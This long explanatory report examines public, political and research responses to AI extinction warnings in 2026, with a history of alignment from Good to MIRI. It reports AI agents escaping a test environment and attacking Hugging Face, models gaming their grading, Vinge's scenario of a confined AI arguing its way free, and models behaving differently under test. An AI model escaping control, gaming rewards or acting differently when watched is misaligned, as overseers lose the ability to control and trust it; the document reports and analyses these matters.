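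After the resignation, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the highest figures yet.

| Date | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Late 2024 | The same | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
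| May to June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | 27% | Jain |
| Reported 16 September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The fall from 53% to 27% between October and June almost certainly comes from differences in wording and samples, since other polls show unease growing over that period. The rise from 27% to 73% could partly come from the same differences. People can also be "concerned" about something they think is unlikely.

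Polls that repeat the same question are safer to compare, and they show less change. In late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to Quinnipiac's result in March. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, the same as in 2023. In Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, but that rise came before Coxon resigned.

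Opinion has clearly divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Much of that change may predate the resignation, but Trump's "hoax" posts probably reinforced it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken a week after the posts, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

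The warnings may have changed how much people cared about AI risk more than whether they thought extinction was likely. In June, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and nearly all of those who thought extinction was likely left it off. Politicians can safely ignore a fear that doesn't affect how people vote. Repeating Jain's question about top issues after September would test the warnings' effect better than asking about extinction again.

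### The White House accord

On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments in "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...". Trump also issued an executive order that day directing federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, but it applied a term that people warning about AI had used for a future danger to all existing AI, including chatbots.

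Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The link between the accord and Coxon's post rests mainly on timing. The accord came three weeks after the post, but that is quick for an agreement among six companies, so some of the work may have begun earlier. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had publicly asked for restraint, and a voluntary accord gave them some without a law. Trump faced an election five weeks later. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

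Someone who thought the danger was a hoax could also have accepted the accord, since it committed the government to very little. The White House probably acted in September because of the warnings, but the accord was voluntary because the administration had long opposed regulation.

### Break-ins, lobbying and an election

The summer's break-ins are the most serious rival explanation for the September alarm. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by RTL Today, said worries had been mounting for weeks because of the attack.

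The break-in made the warnings easier to believe, because people no longer had to imagine an AI that escaped its developers' control. But the break-in can't explain why dozens of members of Congress spoke up between 9 and 11 September. They were answering Coxon and his colleagues, often in posts on the same platform. Congress normally takes August off, which may also have delayed its response to the summer's news.

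Much of the content of the political response came from years of lobbying. The Future of Life Institute and similar groups had been pressing for regulation since well before 2023, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. But these groups had lost many federal fights with broadly the same arguments, so lobbying alone doesn't explain the sudden interest.

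The election gave Democrats a reason to attack Trump for inaction, but it also gave Congress a reason to go home. Voters were already angry about data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, though campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. If so, Coxon had more effect on what candidates talked about than on who won.

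Microsoft published its draft "humanist AI code of conduct" on 14 September, six days after the resignation. The company had probably been writing it for months, and the resignation probably influenced only when it was released.

### Insider standing against fame

Coxon was not a celebrity like Hawking, yet Congress reacted to him faster than officials had reacted to Hawking. His experience inside the laboratories clearly helped. But Leike had been more senior than Coxon. He had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, and his resignation drew about six million views. Leike, however, quit before the break-ins, when AI was much less capable, and he did not have several serving colleagues and a chief executive confirming his account within the week, as Coxon did.

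That confirmation probably mattered most, as Gilman also thought. A serving head of alignment who says there is no plan yet is harder to dismiss because he is describing his own work.

Fame still mattered in the next stage. Solender dates the frenzy in Congress to Coxon's post on Tuesday, while AFP says Amodei "opened the floodgates" on Saturday. Both can be right, since they describe different audiences. Members of Congress were reacting by Wednesday, but the fall in share prices, the plan for a UN Security Council meeting and Trump's posts came after the famous executives had joined in.

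Famous speakers are also easier to attack. Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The attack was shrewd because 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders. A researcher who had resigned and given up shares was much harder to attack this way, which may be why Sacks questioned whether the resignation was genuine.

### How to question a forecaster

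Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, received dozens of press requests within a couple of days of the warnings. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026), she refused to repeat the warnings, saying that people already give modern prophets too much attention. She suggested asking who is making the prediction, whether their social circle may have blinded them, whether they or anyone else would gain if people believed it, what data it is based on, and how well people have predicted such upheavals before.

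These questions weaken Hubinger's percentage more than Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs, which he gave up money to publish. The question about social circles weakens both, because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. Agreement among ten of its researchers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately. Véliz calls the record of past predictions abysmal, which is true of the field's first decades but less true of recent forecasts such as "AI 2027".

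Véliz also argues that most predictions contain veiled orders. A technology executive who says his product will transform history wants people to buy it, and one who says it is terrifying may want power to control it. But she overstates the case by writing as if the warnings came mainly from an executive with something to sell. Coxon had resigned and Hubinger ran a research team. A veiled order can also be worth following, as when a doctor tells a smoker about the risk of cancer.

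Her most useful advice is to question how the forecaster frames the issue. She would ask how dangerous the people and companies that make and use AI are, rather than how dangerous AI is. Many Americans seem to agree. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous agents.

### The warnings of November

Christiano and Hinton repeated the warning in Toronto in November, at the annual Hinton Lectures. Forbes Australia ("'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", November 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In September he had spoken of a meaningful risk. He worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that superintelligence was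 closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

Both men have the technical standing that Galanos found missing from the earlier debate. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, and neither man has to defend a company's share price. They spoke too late to influence the accord, but their audience in Washington has changed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda ("The 2026 Midterms and AI", November 2026). The members who told Solender that they would act in 2027 will soon have the votes to pass a bill, though Trump would still have to sign it.

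## Whether extinction warnings displace concern about present harms

The new Congress will have limited time for AI in 2027, and proposals about superintelligence will compete for it with proposals about harms that AI already causes, such as discriminatory hiring software, chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, and police surveillance. Since 2023, critics have argued that extinction warnings draw attention away from such problems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* told people that year to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although the committee didn't rule out a catastrophe.

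Critics make three different claims about crowding out:

1. Warnings displace public concern. People who read about machines wiping out humanity worry less about biased or intrusive ones.
2. Warnings displace legislation. Lawmakers spend their time on systems that don't exist and neglect the ones in use.
3. Warnings serve the firms that issue them, because they make the product look powerful.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says extinction talk has reduced the policy debate to a contest between speeding up and slowing down, and has drawn customers to the products it warns about. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, focus mostly on legislation, as do Oldenburg and Papyshev in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy,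 makes a similar claim in its subtitle, which calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Voters might keep worrying about biased software while their representatives ignore it, and an extinction warning could help a company raise money without drawing attention away from other causes.

### What extinction headlines did to people's worries

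*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich, is the main test of the claim about public concern. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not style.

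Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, the participants answered one question, about how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up likelihood and severity, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

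| What people rated | Scale | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction claim. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger June study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

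The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of distraction, in which reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because all the participants, including the control group, had lived through the open letters and headlines of 2023. If that coverage had already changed what people worried about, it would have done so in every group, and the experiments could detect only the effect of five more headlines.

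Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks. A participant can give every danger nine out of ten, but a committee chair has to decide which bill gets a hearing. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their article tests the distraction claim only on the three ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding about individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also more cautious than the article's title, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

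Some evidence suggests that extinction warnings don't hold attention well enough to displace much concern about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and found that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story about extinction. But this study and the Zurich experiments came before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave the warnings a far larger audience.

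### The finite pool of worry

A psychological argument suggests that extinction warnings do displace concern about present harms. Elke Weber wrote in 2010, about climate change, that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear takes attention from old ones. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, combine this with Max Weber's idea of charisma, which they extend from people to dangers. Their main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. They compare such threats to the Siberian tiger, which people are much more eager to save than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

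Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes for worrying more about a danger. An intrinsic cause is new evidence, such as a scientific report that the climate is warming faster than expected. An extrinsic cause, such as a gripping film, adds worry without adding evidence. They concede that ChatGPT was an intrinsic cause for worrying a little more about superintelligence, but they think films account for some of the increase. The distinction is useful, but they don't estimate how much of the worry comes from each cause. The evidence has also grown since they wrote. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked a real company.

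Agar and Vilaça fear that extinction warnings about AI will displace concern about climate change, rather than about AI's present harms. That may be the more likely loss. In the February experiment, people who read about extinction also came to see AI as more capable of immediate harm. Someone who decides that AI is powerful may well fear it in several ways at once, and if that extra worry displaces anything, it would be concern about subjects other than AI. Agar and Vilaça offer no measurements, and they allow that the collective pool of worry might grow and that different people can worry about different things. Conservationists also use tigers to raise money for forests where less appealing animals live, so a popular cause sometimes helps related ones.

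### What legislators passed

Bareis and colleagues give several examples of extinction warnings shaping policy. Besides Ursula von der Leyen's use of the 2023 extinction statement, they note that a year later the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a signatory, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made developers legally liable for catastrophes.

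These cases show influence, but they don't show that other concerns were displaced. The European Union later adopted its AI Act, which Oldenburg and Papyshev say mostly targets present harms and draws on the work of scholars who criticise talk of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen moved extinction risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to accept, since Andreessen's manifesto dismisses people who urge caution about technology.

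Neither study was designed to measure displacement. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on existential risk seldom discuss corporate power or infrastructure, but they chose those papers for their focus on existential risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky), Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They argue that every camp, including critics of present harms who regard reform as futile, narrows the choices governments consider. Their argument is based on the texts and doesn't show what governments did.

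American state laws allow a rough check on whether extinction warnings displace concern about present harms, because states have passed laws related to both. Laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, come closest to what people worried about extinction have asked for.

| Subject | States | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | California, New York, Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports; Illinois adds outside audits from 2028 |
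| Companion chatbots | 12 states, nine of them with laws that start in 2027 | Telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, not posing as licensed professionals |
| Discrimination | Illinois (hiring and employment, since January 2026); Colorado (from January 2027) | Limits on biased automated decisions |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, covers the frontier laws, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) covers the chatbot laws. The dates for the discrimination laws come from AI Law Tracker, a compliance website.

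State lawmakers paid more attention to chatbots than to frontier models. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than in any other category. All three states with frontier laws also regulate present harms. New York and California have chatbot laws, and Illinois restricts AI in employment. Tobey and colleagues' *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) reports that, a year after passing its frontier law, California's legislature voted to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, a ban no other state has. Large states with busy legislatures may simply pass more laws of every kind, but passing frontier laws did not stop these three from regulating present harms too.

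The best evidence for displacement is the retreat from broad laws against AI discrimination. Colorado passed one in 2024 but has still not put it into effect. Texas passed a similar bill in 2025 after lawmakers removed many of its duties on private companies, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that in 2026 legislators moved away from such broad bills and gave more scrutiny to frontier models.

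The timing is consistent with displacement, but the IAPP also found that the bills replacing the broad ones dealt mostly with chatbots, health and pricing, which are present concerns too. Broad laws also put duties on every business that uses AI, so many more companies have a reason to lobby against them than against rules for a few large developers. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By mid-2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and Tech Policy Press (2026) suggests that federal pressure may explain the drop.

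Promises of AGI may have threatened state AI laws more than warnings of extinction did. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have blocked rules on both chatbots and frontier models. The Senate rejected it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, argued in Tech Policy Press that promises of AGI helped motivate the ban.

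Counting laws is a crude method that doesn't show how many hours legislators spent on each subject, or which bills advocates never wrote because funders had lost interest. Without the extinction warnings, states might have passed more laws on discrimination.

### Criti-hype and the companies' interests

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel says such critics accept promoters' claims of extraordinary change but recast the benefits as dangers, as if they took start-ups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes", in a passage reproduced in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. He includes academics, who have won grants since at least the 1990s to study the risks of one emerging technology after another. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*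 applies the term to the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and argues that the real dangers are surveillance and data theft.

The argument that dramatic warnings distract from present harms is strongest for products that don't do what their makers claim. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. European campaigners for a ban at first concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software works. A ban written for that danger might not cover an employer who rejects applicants because faulty software judged them nervous. Further campaigning returned the focus to actual harms, so the hype distracted people only temporarily.

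But a critic isn't wrong just because they share a premise with a salesman. Opponents of nuclear weapons agree with the manufacturers that the bombs work. Whether a warning about AI is criti-hype therefore depends on what the systems can do, which has changed a good deal since 2021.

There is some historical support for AI Now's charge that extinction warnings help AI companies. Fear of superintelligence helped lead Sam Altman and Elon Musk to found OpenAI, and AI Now says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It also says the warnings encourage the idea of an arms race with China and so support strict export controls.

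*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that extinction warnings displace concern about present harms into stages and doubts each one. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and it would also explain why more people began to fear AI. Extra investment need not distract anyone from present harms, which companies have reason to worry about because they damage their brands. The paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present problems.

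OpenAI's conduct in the states does not easily fit the simplest version of the charge. It opposed earlier bills on frontier models, although such bills are based on dangers it had warned about. In 2026 it endorsed the Illinois bill, telling legislators that a few large states could set a standard for the whole country. Perhaps the company wants to be seen as powerful without most of the rules that follow, and will accept one mild standard to avoid fifty different state ones.

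### Audits, liability and incident reports

People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms can support some of the same rules. New York's frontier law requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). A similar duty would help regulators notice a chatbot that keeps giving dangerous advice. In 2026 Newsom signed bills from the same legislative session on independent audits and on chatbots. SB 1047 would have used liability to prevent catastrophes, and Oregon's chatbot law uses it on a smaller scale by letting individuals sue.

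*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms would also help lower the risk of extinction. The paper proposes mechanisms for this but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

But rules with the same name can require different work. An auditor checks hiring software for bias by comparing its decisions about men and women, or about different ethnic groups. Auditing a frontier model for signs that it might escape control requires access to the model and specialists who can tell whether it is behaving differently under test. Few people can do that, and a government with a small budget might have to choose between the two kinds of audit. Frontier laws also apply only to the largest developers, so they wouldn't cover a small firm that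 sells biased hiring software.

Liability works much better against present harms than against extinction. A rejected job applicant can sue, and the prospect of many such suits gives a company a reason to test its product. No one would be left to sue after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter only the smaller accidents that might come first. Some proposals address only one of the two concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence, for example, would do nothing for someone wrongly refused a job by existing software.

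## Whether the prophets advanced or delayed work on alignment

Critics of extinction warnings mostly focus on how the warnings affected other causes, but some people who share the fear of extinction complain that the forecasters harmed their own. The forecasters wanted researchers to learn how to control superintelligence before anyone built it. Alignment now has specialist institutes, company teams and regular funding, but the race to build superintelligence is also much further along, and some of its leaders entered it after hearing the warnings.

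### Early warnings without a research programme

I. J. Good described the alignment problem in the same paper in which he forecast its cause. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" of progress once a machine could design a better one. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

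Six years later Good opened his best-known paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument is circular, because people would have to make the machine docile before they could rely on its advice about control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat traces Good's optimism to his wartime work at Bletchley Park, where early computers had helped to defeat Germany. In 1998 Good wrote in a biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. That change of mind probably influenced no one at the time, since it seems only his assistant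 knew about the note until Barrat found it after Good's death.

Barrat says that writers almost always leave out Good's condition about control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did not. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted it and complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he considered two ways of controlling it:

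- Confinement. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.
- Built-in rules. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

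Vinge also thought that laws would not help, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first. Alignment researchers still have to answer these objections. But Vinge took them as reasons to think that nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, and he didn't call for research into better controls. He hoped that people could influence how the singularity began, for example by using computers to extend human intelligence.

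Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since the early 2000s, read Vinge in college and expected whole academic disciplines to grow up around such choices. He recalls in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that none had.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, is the best-documented case of one forecaster alarming another. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates "the onset of my unease" to the day in 1998 when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The same book encouraged Shane Legg to build AGI, whereas Joy wanted people to stop.

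A physicist also influenced Joy, telling him in the summer of 1999 that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had thought growth in computing power might end around 2010, but he now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, enough to make Kurzweil's forecast possible.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that countries would agree not to pursue some kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons and a code of conduct for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath, but he didn't propose research on making intelligent machines safe. Others were calmer. His friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil, though a famous optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy's essay became well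 known, but there is little sign that it started any work on alignment.

### Yudkowsky's change of aim

Organised work on alignment grew out of an institute that set out to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July and gives the original name as the Singularity Institute. The institute, now called MIRI, says in its own history that the founders assumed an intelligence greater than ours would also be more moral.

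Yudkowsky reconstructs his reasoning from 1997 in an essay called *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, with a warning that his memory may have tidied it up:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, no action is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect a decision.
2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
3. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem needs a superintelligence.
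4. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity is saying either that this would be right or that nothing is right. If nothing is right, there is no reason not to build it.

The main mistake is in the fourth step, where Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind able to work out what is right would be bound to do it. But a machine could understand human morality perfectly and still pursue something else.

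Yudkowsky noticed the alignment problem before he changed his plans. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, about how to design a benevolent AI, but he still wanted to press ahead. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the change to late 2002, when he saw what his earlier designs would have done. MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003. Yudkowsky credits the change to his better understanding of how a system optimises for a goal, so another prophet did not convert him.

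He also describes why stopping was hard. AI researchers who admitted they weren't ready to write code lost status at once, because colleagues and the public wanted to see a project. He admits that he too had argued that anyone who delayed for safety would lose to rivals who didn't care about it. Vinge had said much the same about bans in 1993, and Sam Altman used similar reasoning in 2015 when he proposed what became OpenAI.

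Some readers of that essay, published in 2008, were unconvinced. One, whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg, thought that researchers who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved safety first was unlikely to be the first to build one. Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later.

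### Bostrom's book and the first large donors

The warnings attracted little money until about 2014. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long explanation of why he wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rests on the claims that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals would lead it to protect itself and gather resources. Such a machine could destroy people without hating them. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, made the same point in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, where he described extinction as a side effect of a machine using every available resource for its goal.

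Yudkowsky had been making these arguments for years, and the book's main contribution was probably to give them academic standing. *Machine Smart*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that stories about machines with no use for us go back to the golems of the Talmud, and that philosophers had now taken up the subject.

Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did, and they weren't saying that superintelligence was close. He said they wanted research to begin because the work might take several decades. He described the resources for studying the danger as "small but increasing".

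Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. The timing suggests that the book helped, but Musk had heard about the danger of AI from Demis Hassabis about two years earlier. Hassabis, who was trying to build AGI, deserves part of the credit for the first large safety grant.

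Karnofsky's change of mind is more telling because he began as a critic. By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and he made risks from advanced AI a priority. He said he did so because AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution, few other donors were working on the danger, and money could help. He saw at least a 10% chance of AI that powerful within 20 years.

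Open Philanthropy also hired Muehlhauser from MIRI, so the warnings reached this funder partly through its own staff. But a donor could reasonably have taken AI more seriously in 2016 without reading Bostrom, because the technology had improved. Neural networks had begun to outperform older methods at recognising images in 2012, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. This progress would explain why Karnofsky thought powerful systems might come soon, but it doesn't explain as well why he expected them to be dangerous.

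### How many people work on it

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on what they include:

- People. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. He listed organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each. This method probably misses academics who study the subject outside any safety group.
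- Money. McAleese had earlier added up Open Philanthropy's published grants and put its spending on AI safety at about $336 million by the middle of 2023. The total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.
- Papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. Its definition was broad and covered topics such as algorithmic fairness and explaining a model's decisions, so the share that dealt with controlling superintelligence must have been much smaller.

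These figures show that the field had grown from one small institute to more than a thousand people, but none is recent enough to show how it responded to the events of 2026.

The prophets' followers built much of the field. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) cites research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists had built the field around their concern with alignment. Effective altruists try to work out which forms of giving do the most good, and many of Bostrom's readers were among them. Farrell, a political scientist, thinks that a "monocultural community" has largely captured the debate about AI. His criticism supports the claim that the prophets shaped the field, because people with other interests would have built a different one.

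### Attention, money and results

The prophets have brought alignment more attention and money than solutions. MIRI began a large research effort in 2017, but in December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the effort had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI said that neither it nor anyone else had made much progress on alignment relative to what was needed.

MIRI then put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it had lost hope in a technical solution and become somewhat more hopeful about public opinion. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present to estimate the chance of doom. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that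 people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They would rather enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that MIRI could contribute most in the longer run through research, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI (2024) also said it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would support its new political work.

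MIRI judges the field harshly, and because it wants a halt to AI development, it has reason to stress how little research has achieved. But Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which is still building AI, has also admitted that the company has no plan yet for superintelligence.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). His reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

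The evidence for these claims varies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. The claim about OpenAI rests mainly on Altman's word, because the reason he gave Musk in 2015 was that someone other than Google should build AGI first. Altman may have got the idea that AGI was coming, and dangerous, from Yudkowsky or from Bostrom, whose book he had recommended on his blog that February. But Altman's 2023 post was also a jab at Yudkowsky, who fears AGI and had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's likely end, so saying he had sped it up was an effective insult.

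Dai makes a more careful version of the charge. Around 2013 MIRI planned to build a world-altering "Friendly AI" itself. Dai argues that this predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or resources. In 2004 Dai had already suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes, such as enhancing human intelligence.

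The physicist Steven Byrnes replied that Dai had treated two decisions as one, the decision to build a Friendly AI and the decision to talk loudly about superintelligence. Byrnes doubted that the plan to build one had much effect, because he guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and did not see it as a competitor. He thought that the talk probably did bring superintelligence closer, but that it also helped create the alignment field. He had not been involved at the time, and he described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy.

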